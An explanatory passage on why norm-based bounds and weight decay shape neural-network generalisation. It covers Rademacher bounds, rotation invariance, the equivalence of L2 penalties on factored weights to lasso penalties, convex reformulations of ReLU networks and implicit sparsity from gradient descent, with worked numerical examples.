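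Suppose two patients have measurements (1, 1) and (1, −1) for two genes. A model that uses only the first gene, with a coefficient between −1 and 1, gives both patients the same output. Its best agreement with the patients' random signs is 1 when the signs are equal and 0 when they differ, so the complexity, which is the average, is ½. If the model can use both genes, with |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ 1, it can also match signs that differ, and the complexity rises to 1. Tightening the limit on the coefficients to ½ offsets the extra input and brings the complexity back to ½.

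Suppose that the error on each patient lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the prediction does. A standard theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + 2R(F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The random signs come from imagining a second sample of n patients, each paired with a patient from the first. The gap between the average errors on the two samples is an average of n differences. Swapping the patients in a pair flips the sign of their difference, and both orders are equally likely. The largest gap over the class therefore measures how closely the class can match random signs. With 300 patients and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.24, so the bound can be below 1 only if R(F) is below 0.38. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible error.

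### From the number of weights to their size

Early theorems about generalisation counted a network's weights and asked for at least as many training examples, up to a constant. In practice, networks often predicted well with far fewer. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. The theorem concerns classification by networks of S-shaped neurons, with ℓ layers of any width. Suppose that the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most A. The conference version, by Bartlett, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, compares the probability of misclassifying a new example with the share of training examples that the network fails to classify correctly by a clear margin. For a fixed margin and range of inputs, the first exceeds the second by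 at most about

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log(p)/n)

where c is a constant and some logarithmic factors are left out. This is a lasso-type limit applied to each neuron, and the number of inputs enters only through its logarithm, as in the slow rate. Bartlett saw the result as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which ends training before the weights grow large. But the bound deteriorates quickly with depth, because the exponent of cA is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten.

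### The cost of depth

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) examines which limits on a ReLU network's weights restrict what it can fit, however wide it is. An L1 limit on the weights into each neuron does this, but an L2 limit does not once there are more than two layers of weights. Replacing a neuron with H copies of itself, and having a neuron in the next layer average them, leaves the function unchanged. The averaging neuron's H incoming weights are each 1/H, so their L1 norm is still 1 but their L2 norm is only 1/√H. A wide network can therefore scale up its output while staying within the L2 limit. Weight decay avoids this problem because it adds up the squared weights of the whole network, and every copy increases the total.

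Their bound has three factors: the complexity of linear functions under the same kind of norm, the product of the layers' norms, and 2^(D−1), where D is the number of weight matrices. They also proved that if the limit applies to the total size of all the weights, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with depth in the worst case, because the layers' effects multiply rather than add. For example, if each of ten layers doubles its input, the ten factors of 2 add up to only 20, but the output grows 1,024-fold.

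The same paper introduced the path norm, which rescaling does not affect. It is the sum, over every path from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along that path. For the two-neuron network in the earlier table, leaving out the biases, it is (2 + 1)·3 + (1 + 3)·2 = 17. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 tripled the ordinary L1 penalty but left the path norm at 17. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, for layered networks, limiting the path norm allows the same functions as taking the largest L1 norm of any neuron's weights in each layer and limiting the product of these across layers.

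Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed the factor of 2 per layer. The older proof strips off one layer at a time and doubles the bound at each step. They carried out the same steps on an exponential of the quantity and took the logarithm at the end, which turns 2^D into D·log 2. Tuning a free parameter then reduces the dependence to √D. For ReLU networks without biases, whose inputs have length at most B, their theorem is

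R(F) ≤ B · (√(2·log(2)·D) + 1) · M₁M₂…M_D / √n

Here M₁ is the limit on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of the first layer's weight matrix, M₂ is the limit for the second layer, and so on.

### The bound for a small network

Without its biases, the two-neuron network has only six weights. The Frobenius norm is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 3.87 for the first layer and √(9 + 4) = 3.61 for the output layer, so their product is 13.96. With D = 2 and inputs of length at most 1, R(F) is at most 37.2/√n. For 300 samples, the resulting bound on the gap, 2R(F), is 4.3, although the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about 554,000 samples.

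The product also depends on how the neurons are scaled. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 raises the product from 13.96 to 45.7, while the best possible scaling lowers it only to 13.0.

Depth makes the problem much worse. Suppose a hidden layer of 50 neurons copies the outputs of the layer before it. Its matrix has 50 weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its Frobenius norm is √50 ≈ 7.07. Adding ten such layers leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the product of the layers' norms by about 300 million.

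Golowich and colleagues also proved an L1 version of the bound, in which the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of its neurons. This norm is 1 for a copying layer, so adding ten such layers barely changes the bound. The advantage depends on sparse connections. If each of the 50 neurons instead has 50 incoming weights of 0.14, both norms are about 7.

A better proof cannot remove the product M₁M₂…M_D from the bound, because a class with these layer limits contains every function that multiplies ReLU(u·x) by that product, where u has length 1. For two layers and inputs of length exactly B, these functions alone have more than an eighth of the complexity that the theorem allows. The theorem is therefore fairly tight for the class as a whole. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) derives lower bounds with a similar argument, based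 on the linear functions inside such a class. The theorem's bound is large because the class contains many networks that fit noise far better than the trained one does.

The explicit dependence on depth is easier to remove. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) eliminates the factor √D except when nearly all the early layers are close to rank one, meaning that each passes on little more than a single combination of its inputs. The bound still contains the product of Frobenius norms.

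A product also appears in a lower bound on the error of every method. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, studied regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, where the true function is a ReLU network with L1-limited weights. They proved that any method's worst-case squared error is at least proportional to V√(log(p)/n), where V is a product of L1 limits over the layers. The lasso's slow rate depends on n and p in the same way.

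### L1 limits, L2 limits and the number of inputs

The L1 bound of Golowich and colleagues contains the factor √(D + 1 + log p). In a two-layer network, increasing p from a thousand inputs to a million raises this factor by 30%. The L2 bound does not depend explicitly on p, but it contains the length of the input vectors, which grows like √p if every input has a similar scale.

Linear models show the difference most clearly. Under an L1 limit of M, the model that best matches the random signs puts all its weight on the input most correlated with them. The complexity is therefore M times the average effective noise, calculated with random signs in place of the real noise. If each input has mean square 1, this is at most M√(2·log(2p)/n). Under an L2 limit of M, the best match combines all the inputs, and the bound is M√(p/n). The table gives both bounds for 300 patients, with M just large enough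 to allow the true coefficients.

| True coefficients | Inputs | Bound with L1 limit | Bound with L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal to 1, the rest 0 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 equal to 1, the rest 0 | 1,000,000 | 3.1 | 183 |
| 1,000 equal to 0.1 | 1,000 | 22.5 | 5.8 |

The L1 limit is better when only a few inputs matter, and the L2 limit is better when they all matter a little. Tibshirani found the same pattern in simulations of the lasso and ridge regression.

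### Rotation invariance

Proving that L2-penalised methods need more data as p grows requires a lower bound on the number of samples, not just an upper bound that grows with p. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved such a bound for classification. In the worst case, any rotation-invariant method, including L2-penalised logistic regression, needs a number of samples proportional to p, even if a single input determines the label without noise. With an L1 penalty chosen on held-out data, logistic regression needs a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with p, and polynomially with the number of relevant inputs, the size of their coefficients and the desired accuracy.

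A method is rotation invariant if applying the same rotation to all input vectors, in both training and new data, leaves its predictions unchanged. L2-penalised logistic regression has this property because rotating the coefficients along with the data preserves both the predictions and the length of the coefficient vector, which determines the penalty. Rotation can change an L1 penalty, which depends on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For example, rotating the coefficients (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises that sum from 1 to about 1.41.

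Ng's proof starts from the classical result that, for any method, there is a linear classification rule and a distribution of inputs for which reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to p/ε. Such a rule depends on one direction in the space of inputs. The proof rotates the data so that this direction lies along the first input. The first input alone then determines the label, but a rotation-invariant method makes the same predictions as before, so it needs just as many samples.

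In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1-penalised model's error stayed low as the number of inputs rose to 1,000. The L2-penalised model's error quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The argument covers neural networks trained by gradient descent from a rotation-symmetric start, such as independent Gaussian weights with equal variance. Ng stated this without proof, and *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) proved it for networks with a fully connected input layer. Each training example changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a multiple of its input vector. Rotating the data therefore rotates these changes, and the symmetric start makes the rotated starting weights as likely as the original ones. The later layers receive the same values as before, provided their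 updates depend on the data only through the first layer's outputs.

Weight decay preserves this symmetry, because shrinking and rotating a vector gives the same result in either order. An L1 penalty on the first layer breaks the symmetry, and so does Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Ng's lower bound then no longer applies, but this alone does not prove that the network needs fewer samples.

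Warmuth and colleagues also studied a case with p possible input vectors, which consist of +1s and −1s and are orthogonal to one another. The response equals one entry of the vector. After k training examples, any such network has an expected squared error of at least 1 − k/(p − 1), compared with 1 for always predicting zero. With 1,000 inputs and 300 examples, the error is at least about 0.70. A "spindly" network, which connects each input to the output through its own chain of two weights, avoids this limit. Its error falls like log(p)/k under gradient descent, even without a penalty.

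The gap remains even when there are more samples than inputs. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that the spindly network's error still grows only with log p when the responses contain noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression with p independent Gaussian inputs, of which s are relevant. The excess error of every rotation-invariant method is at least proportional to (p − 1)/n, while a spindly network achieves s·log(p)/n up to a constant. With p = 1,000 and s = 10, the numerators are 999 and about 69. The difficulty comes from the randomness of the labels, since rotation-invariant methods could recover the coefficients exactly if each training example came with its true probability instead of a yes or no.

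The inputs in these examples vary equally in every direction. Measurements of real genes are correlated, and if the signal lies along a few directions of large variation, a rotation-invariant method may need far fewer samples.

### How tight norm-based bounds are now

For deep networks, bounds based on weight norms remain far above the observed errors. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as mostly vacuous by a wide margin. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) adds that some are impossible to compute and that others correlate negatively with how well networks generalise, so they can rank a worse network above a better one.

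There is recent progress for networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measured how far the hidden weights move during training instead of how large they are. For a network with a single output, their path norm is

Σⱼ |aⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁽⁰⁾‖

where aⱼ is the outgoing weight of neuron j, wⱼ holds its incoming weights and wⱼ⁽⁰⁾ holds their random starting values. Training often moves the hidden weights by much less than their own length, so this sum can be far smaller than the ordinary path norm. The resulting bound depends on the width only through a logarithm, and a lower bound matches it up to a constant factor. In their experiments it stayed below 1 for networks with many more parameters than training examples. This result supports limiting the distance from the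 starting weights, whereas the lasso and weight decay pull the weights towards zero.

For deep networks, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds that are exponentially tighter than those based on products of norms. Some of the tightest numerical guarantees do not use weight norms at all. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, bounded the error of an image classifier by adding three measured quantities, each with a margin for sampling error:

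- the error of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's last hidden layer
- how often that classifier and the network disagree
- how often the network's predictions change when a fifth of the training data is left out

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the method guaranteed an error of at most 12.4% for one network. For another, the guaranteed limit was within 8 percentage points of the error on test data. The method uses all three quantities as measured on examples that the relevant networks had not trained on, so it resembles cross-validation. It can certify that a network predicts well, but it doesn't show whether a penalty on the weights helped.

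Rademacher bounds also differ in form from the lasso's theorems. Lederer (2022), in *Statistical Guarantees for Sparse Deep Learning*, points out that these bounds require a bounded loss, which rules out the ordinary squared error, and that they apply to fixed limits on the weights, while practitioners use penalties. Golowich and colleagues note that a standard remedy for the second problem is to apply the bound to a series of limits at once, then use the one that fits the trained network. Lederer instead uses the effective noise to derive oracle inequalities for penalised networks.

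Even if a bound of this kind were tight, it could not be used to tell which weights are zero. In the 50-neuron gene network, a first layer with 50,000 weights of 0.01 has the same Frobenius norm, √5, as one with five weights of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The theorem therefore gives both networks the same bound, although the first uses all 1,000 genes and the second uses at most five. L1 limits have the same problem, since 1,000 weights of 0.001 into a neuron have the same sum as a single weight of 1.

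## Why an L2 penalty on a network's weights acts like a lasso

Capacity bounds cover every network whose weights satisfy a limit, whether or not any of those weights are zero. If we consider only the global minimiser of a penalised error, then for some networks we can work out which of its weights are zero. Weight decay rarely produces zeros in linear regression, but it can remove whole neurons from a ReLU network because the network multiplies its weights together.

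### A penalty on two factors

Suppose a model uses two weights u and w only through their product θ = uw. Since (|u| − |w|)² cannot be negative,

(u² + w²)/2 ≥ |uw| = |θ|

and the two sides are equal when |u| = |w|. For θ = 6, the pair (6, 1) costs 18.5, the pair (3, 2) costs 6.5 and the pair (√6, √6) costs 6. The error on the data depends only on θ, so a minimiser always uses the cheapest pair. Minimising the error plus λ(u² + w²)/2 over u and w therefore gives the same θ as minimising the error plus λ|θ|. An L2 penalty on the factors is an L1 penalty on their product.

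The identity has been rediscovered several times. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) calls the link between weight decay and sparsity folklore and traces the inequality argument to Srebro and colleagues. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, credit a 1998 paper with an early version for neural networks, which became well known only after others rediscovered it in 2015. Statisticians have used the identity to replace the lasso's penalty, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth one. Some engineers now deliberately factor a network's weights for the same reason.

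### Diagonal linear networks

The identity applies directly to the "spindly" network of Warmuth and colleagues, which theorists usually call a diagonal linear network. Its chains of two weights compute

f(x) = u₁w₁x₁ + u₂w₂x₂ + … + uₚwₚxₚ

which is a linear model with coefficients θⱼ = uⱼwⱼ. With weight decay, training minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (uⱼ² + wⱼ²)

Applying the identity to each input turns the second term into λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, so the minimiser is exactly the lasso solution.

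The earlier example with orthonormal inputs, least-squares coefficients of 3 and 0.4, and λ = 0.5 shows how the zeros arise. For an input with least-squares coefficient z, the network minimises ½(z − uw)² + ¼(u² + w²). Both slopes are zero when

(z − uw)w = 0.5u and (z − uw)u = 0.5w

Non-zero weights can satisfy these equations only if they are equal and z − uw is 0.5, or they have opposite signs and z − uw is −0.5. For z = 3, the first case gives uw = 2.5, so the weights are both 1.58 or both −1.58. For z = 0.4, the first case requires equal weights with a product of −0.1, and the second requires weights of opposite sign with a product of 0.9. Both are impossible, so the only solution is u = w = 0. The network's coefficients are therefore 2.5 and 0, the same as with soft thresholding. An L2 penalty of the same strength on the coefficients themselves would give 2 and 0.27.

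The pull of an L2 penalty on a weight weakens as the weight approaches zero. When two weights u and w are multiplied together, the pull of the data weakens too, because the data pull u with a force proportional to w. When both weights are small, the penalty's pull is therefore stronger than the data's whenever the remaining error z − uw is smaller than λ in size.

All theorems about the lasso's global minimiser therefore hold for a diagonal network with weight decay, including the slow rate, the fast rate under the restricted eigenvalue condition, and support recovery under the irrepresentable condition. The network also has the lasso's shrinkage bias and early false discoveries. The objective is not convex in u and w, and training that starts at exactly u = w = 0 never leaves that point. But *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) recounts Hoff's 2017 result that every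 local minimum is global, so any local minimum that training reaches is the lasso solution.

Longer chains of factors give a different penalty. Kolb and colleagues proved that if D factors multiply to give θ, the smallest possible average of their squares is |θ|^(2/D). With three factors, the penalty is |θ|^(2/3), which is not convex. Raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.001 adds 0.01 to this penalty, while raising one from 1 to 1.001 adds only 0.0007. The lasso penalty increases by 0.001 in both cases. Like the adaptive lasso, the three-factor penalty shrinks small coefficients strongly and large ones weakly, but its objective can have local minima that are not global.

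### From coefficients to neurons

A ReLU neuron contributes a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output, where w is now the vector of incoming weights. Rescaling the neuron by c leaves this contribution unchanged, and if the penalty excludes the bias, its smallest value over all c is

min ½(c²‖w‖² + a²/c²) = |a|·‖w‖

The minimum occurs when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. Parhi and Nowak call this the neural balance theorem. It holds for every ReLU neuron in any architecture, at any global minimiser of a weight-decay objective.

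In the two-neuron network from the earlier table, half the sum of squared weights is 7 for each neuron. The products |a|·‖w‖ are 6.71 and 6.32, so balancing the weights lowers the total penalty from 14 to 13.03. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 would raise its half-sum to 250 but leave its product at 6.71, so the minimum penalty does not depend on how the weights are scaled.

For a network with one hidden layer, weight decay is equivalent to the penalty

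λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖

where j runs over the neurons. If every incoming vector is rescaled to length 1, this becomes λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|, which is a lasso penalty on the output weights. Each neuron plays the part of an input variable, and the penalty can set its output weight to exactly zero. When the network has several outputs, the output weights of each neuron form a group and the penalty becomes a group lasso. Unlike an ordinary lasso, the network also chooses the features, because training adjusts the direction of each wⱼ.

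This penalty selects neurons regardless of which inputs they use. A neuron with a weight of 1 on a single gene has ‖w‖ = 1, and so does a neuron with a weight of about 0.032 on each of the 1,000 genes. Weight decay might reduce the 50-neuron gene network to five neurons, but each of the five would normally still use all 1,000 measurements. Rotating the inputs also leaves ‖w‖ unchanged, so Ng's lower bound still applies.

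An L1 penalty on all the weights does not give a lasso over neurons. Its smallest value for each neuron under rescaling is 2√(|a|·‖w‖₁), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights. The square root makes the penalty non-convex in the size of the neuron's contribution, so the lasso's theory does not apply directly. The penalty can still set individual incoming weights to zero, which an L2 norm does not encourage.

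### The convex reformulation

The penalty is now an L1 penalty, but the training problem is still not convex, because the features ReLU(wⱼ·x) depend on weights that training also adjusts. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) removes this obstacle for networks with one hidden layer, using the fact that a ReLU neuron can be active on only certain subsets of a fixed training set.

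For the two patients with measurements (1, 1) and (1, −1), a neuron without a bias has four possible activation patterns, because it can switch on for both patients, only the first, only the second, or neither. If w₁ + w₂ is positive and w₁ − w₂ is negative, the neuron switches on only for the first patient, and its outputs are w₁ + w₂ and 0. Within each pattern, the outputs are linear in the weights.

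The reformulation lists every possible pattern i and gives it a diagonal matrix Gᵢ, with a 1 for each patient the pattern switches on and a 0 for the others. It then gives each pattern two coefficient vectors: vᵢ for neurons with a positive output weight and v′ᵢ for neurons with a negative one. The problem becomes

minimise ½‖y − Σᵢ GᵢX(vᵢ − v′ᵢ)‖² + λ Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖v′ᵢ‖)

subject to the constraint that each vector really produces its pattern. For vᵢ, this means that the entries of Xvᵢ are at least zero for the patients in pattern i and at most zero for the rest. This is a group lasso with linear constraints, and it is convex. Each non-zero vᵢ gives one neuron of an optimal network, with incoming weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and output weight √‖vᵢ‖. Each non-zero v′ᵢ gives a neuron with a negative output weight in the same way.

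Pilanci and Ergen proved that the convex problem and the original one have the same minimum value if the network has at least as many neurons as the sparsest optimal solution. That number is at most n + 1, so 301 neurons are always enough for 300 patients. The theorem covers the 50-neuron gene network only if some optimal solution uses 50 neurons or fewer.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. If the data matrix has rank r, there are at most

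2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

patterns, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The table gives this limit for 300 patients, assuming that no measurement is redundant.

| Genes measured | Rank | Largest number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 600 |
| 10 | 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 | 300 | 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

For a fixed rank, the time needed to solve the convex problem grows polynomially with the number of samples. It grows exponentially with the rank, and Pilanci and Ergen note that no method can avoid this unless P = NP, even for networks with two neurons. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) points out that sparse neurons would greatly reduce the number of patterns. If each neuron used only two of the 1,000 genes, there would be 499,500 pairs with at most 600 patterns each, or about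 300 million in total.

In practice, researchers solve the problem for a random sample of patterns. Pilanci and Ergen reported that this often gave better results than ordinary training. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Kim and Pilanci that a relaxed version of the problem with sampled patterns comes within a logarithmic factor of the global minimum.

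The reformulation also describes the points where ordinary training can stop. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) showed that every stationary point of the original objective is an optimum of the convex problem restricted to some subset of the patterns. Training that stops at a stationary point other than a global minimum has in effect solved a group lasso with some of the features missing.

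A group lasso does not automatically have good statistical guarantees, however. Two patterns may differ for only one patient, and moving a coefficient vector from one to the other then changes only that patient's prediction. The features for the two patterns are then nearly duplicates, like the step functions that Bickel and colleagues used to show how the restricted eigenvalue condition can fail. The convex form makes the global minimiser computable in principle, but it does not ensure the conditions needed for the fast rate or for selection consistency.

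### What the penalty means for the fitted function

With a single input, weight decay penalises bending in the fitted function. The graph of a·ReLU(wx + b) is flat on one side of x = −b/w and sloped on the other, and its slope changes by a|w| from left to right. The penalty Σⱼ |aⱼ||wⱼ| therefore adds up the sizes of the slope changes. This sum equals ∫|f″(x)| dx, the total amount of bending, if no two neurons bend the function in opposite directions at the same point.

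Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, derived the exact cost of a function f. With unpenalised biases and no limit on the number of neurons, the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. Consider the data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The function 1 − |x − 1| passes through all three, and its slope changes once, from 1 to −1, so its cost is 2. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x). The four weights have size 1, so half the sum of their squares is indeed 2. The second term in the formula matters for functions such as f(x) = 2x, which doesn't bend but still needs neurons. Its cost is 4. A direct linear connection from input to output, without a penalty, would remove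 this term.

Lasso theory carries over to this setting, with one kink, or slope change, in place of each coefficient. Since the penalty is an L1 norm of the second derivative, some minimiser has only a few kinks and is straight between them. Parhi and Nowak describe a theorem that, when the network has a direct linear connection, some optimal function always has fewer kinks than there are data points. A network with at least as many neurons as data points can represent this function. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) identifies it as a locally adaptive linear spline, a piecewise linear curve that bends more in some regions than in others. A penalty on ∫f″(x)² dx instead produces a smoothing spline, which spreads out its bending as ridge regression spreads weight across coefficients.

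But a sparse minimiser need not be the only one. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Three functions fit them perfectly:

- straight lines from point to point, with kinks at 1 and 2
- the single neuron 2·ReLU(x − 1.5), with one kink
- a curve that is flat up to 1, follows (x − 1)² from 1 to 2, and continues with slope 2

In all three, the slope rises from 0 to 2 without ever falling, so they all have a penalty of 2. Weight decay therefore penalises one neuron as much as the infinitely many that the curve requires. Savarese and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on ten points with very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum penalty, but they computed different functions, and neither function simply joined neighbouring points with straight lines. A theorem about finding the true neurons therefore needs conditions that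 exclude such ties.

When a network has several inputs, each neuron bends the function along a flat surface instead of at a point. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) extended the penalty formula to this case with the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every such surface. Parhi and Nowak describe the resulting penalty as a measure of bending over all directions and positions. It favours functions that bend along few surfaces, but it does not favour surfaces that depend on only a few inputs.

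### Error rates from the lasso and its matrix version

A diagonal network with weight decay is a lasso, so existing methods for analysing the lasso can predict how the network's error changes with the amount of data. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025, revised 2026) for independent Gaussian inputs and noisy responses. In their setting, the typical size of the i-th true coefficient falls like i^(−γ), where γ is greater than ½, so the coefficients are not exactly sparse.

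The table gives their rates for the excess error, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. Their λ scales the penalty relative to the sum of squared errors instead of the average, so its values are not comparable with those given earlier.

| Samples n and penalty λ | Excess error |
|---|---|
| n far below p, λ far below √(n/p) | n^(−1+1/(2γ)) + 1/log(p/n) |
| n close to p, λ far below 1 | λ^(−2/3) |
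| n far above p, λ far below √(n/p) | p/n |
| λ far above both √(n/p) and n/p^(γ+½), but far below n/√p | (λ√p/n)^(2−1/γ) |
| λ between √(n/p) and n/p^(γ+½), far from both | (λp/n)² |

If the penalty is too weak, adding data can increase the error. The term 1/log(p/n), which comes from fitting noise, grows as n approaches p. Near n = p, cutting an already small λ by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the error by 100. Once n is well above p, the error falls again.

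Over a wide range of sample sizes, the best λ is close to √(n/p), up to logarithms. This matches the rule from the slow-rate proof, because √(n/p) is also the size of the effective noise in this scaling. With this λ, the error falls like n^(−1+1/(2γ)) until n reaches about p^(2γ). For γ = 1 this rate is 1/√n, as in the slow rate, and for large γ it approaches 1/n, as in the fast rate. Up to logarithms, no method can achieve a better rate in this setting, even one designed with knowledge of how the true coefficients were generated. Each fitted coefficient behaves like its true value plus Gaussian noise, followed by soft thresholding.

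Defilippis and colleagues found almost the same rates for a network whose neurons square their inputs. Apart from scaling and a constant, this network computes Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² = x·Sx, where S = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of S's eigenvalues, which are all nonnegative. Weight decay is therefore a nuclear-norm penalty on S, which is an L1 penalty on its eigenvalues and can set some of them to exactly zero. This penalty selects a small number of directions in the space of inputs. Except for the noise-fitting term, the rates have the same form with n/p in place of n, so the quadratic network needs about p times as many samples.

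The two mappings are exact, but the error analysis is partly heuristic. It relies on the state evolution equations, which researchers have proved only in the limit where n grows in proportion to p (or to p² for the quadratic network) and λ stays fixed. Defilippis and colleagues assumed that the equations also hold for other combinations of n, p and λ, and stated this as a conjecture. Their simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agree closely with the predictions. The analysis describes the global minimiser but not how training reaches it.

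### Sparsity without a penalty

Gradient descent on a factored linear model can favour sparse solutions even without weight decay, if the weights start close to zero. Let θⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², with every uⱼ² and vⱼ² starting at a small number α. Each factor changes at a speed proportional to its size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how well input j matches the remaining error. When α is tiny, a modest difference in growth rates produces a very large ratio between coefficients.

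The earlier example, with one sample, inputs (2, 1) and response 2, shows the effect. Plain gradient descent on the coefficients from zero reaches the L2 solution, (0.8, 0.4), instead of the L1 solution, (1, 0). In the factored model, the first coefficient's logarithm grows about twice as fast as the second's. With very small steps, training ends at about (0.95, 0.10) from α = 0.01 and about (0.995, 0.010) from α = 0.0001.

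Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on the distance between the result and the smallest-L1 solution as α shrinks. The distance is proportional to α^(1−ϱ) for two factors and to α for three or more. They assumed that a perfect fit exists, that the data allow more than one, and that only one has the smallest L1 norm. Earlier upper bounds were too pessimistic or contained unknown constants.

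The number ϱ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data, measures how close the unused inputs come to replacing the used ones without raising the L1 norm. In the example, one unit of the second input replaces half a unit of the first, so ϱ = ½ and the distance shrinks like √α. This is why dividing α by 100 reduced the second coefficient only tenfold. With three factors, starting from the same α = 0.0001 would leave that coefficient at about 0.0007.

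In Matt and Stöger's experiments with noisy data, ϱ was very close to 1. At ϱ = 0.95, dividing α by 100 would reduce the distance to the L1 solution by only about a fifth, so a two-factor model can remain far from that solution at any realistic starting scale. The models with three or more factors came closer.

Even the exact smallest-L1 fit is not what the lasso's prediction theorems describe, because it reproduces the noise in the training responses. Those theorems require λ to exceed the effective noise. Stopping training early can play the same role, as Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, showed. If the coefficients θ = uw start at a very small size ε, define the rescaled time

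s = 2t / log(1/ε)

where t is the training time. Without weight decay, the average of the coefficients over training up to time s then approximately minimises the lasso objective with λ = 1/s. Here λ is again measured against the sum of squared errors.

The case of orthonormal inputs explains the average, if the inputs are scaled so that the sum and the average of the squared errors are interchangeable. A coefficient with least-squares value z stays near zero until s = 1/|z| and then jumps to z. For z = 3, the jump comes at s = ⅓, so by s = 2 the coefficient has been 3 for five-sixths of the time and its average is 2.5. For z = 0.4, the jump doesn't come until s = 2.5, so the average at s = 2 is still 0. These averages are the lasso coefficients for λ = 0.5. The current values at s = 2 are 3 and 0, without any shrinkage.

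Berthier proved that the correspondence is exact in the limit of small ε if each coefficient on the lasso path, divided by λ, moves in only one direction as λ falls. Otherwise there is a gap, which the theorem bounds by a measure of how far the path violates this condition. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three samples and four inputs. In the examples Berthier plotted, the averaged coefficients had a lasso objective within 4% of the minimum, and the gap was about ten times smaller when the condition held. Those problems are tiny, but the theorem applies to any number of inputs and requires no assumption about how the data were generated.

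### Deeper networks

The convex account does not extend to standard deep networks in the same form. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, studied networks with D weight matrices and several outputs. They first removed the ReLU, so that the network simply multiplies its matrices together. The smallest value of half the sum of squared weights is then

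(D/2) Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/D)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the product, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. For D = 2 this is the nuclear norm, which is convex. For D = 3 it is not. Singular values of (9, 0) and (4.5, 4.5) both cost 9 with two matrices, but with three they cost 6.5 and 8.2. Greater depth therefore strengthens the preference for matrices of low rank.

A convex reformulation of this kind works only if the minimum of the original problem equals the best lower bound from its convex dual. Wang and colleagues proved that, for three or more matrices, the two differ unless all the non-zero singular values are equal. For standard ReLU networks with three weight matrices, they proved that the two are equal when the data matrix has rank one, and left the general case open.

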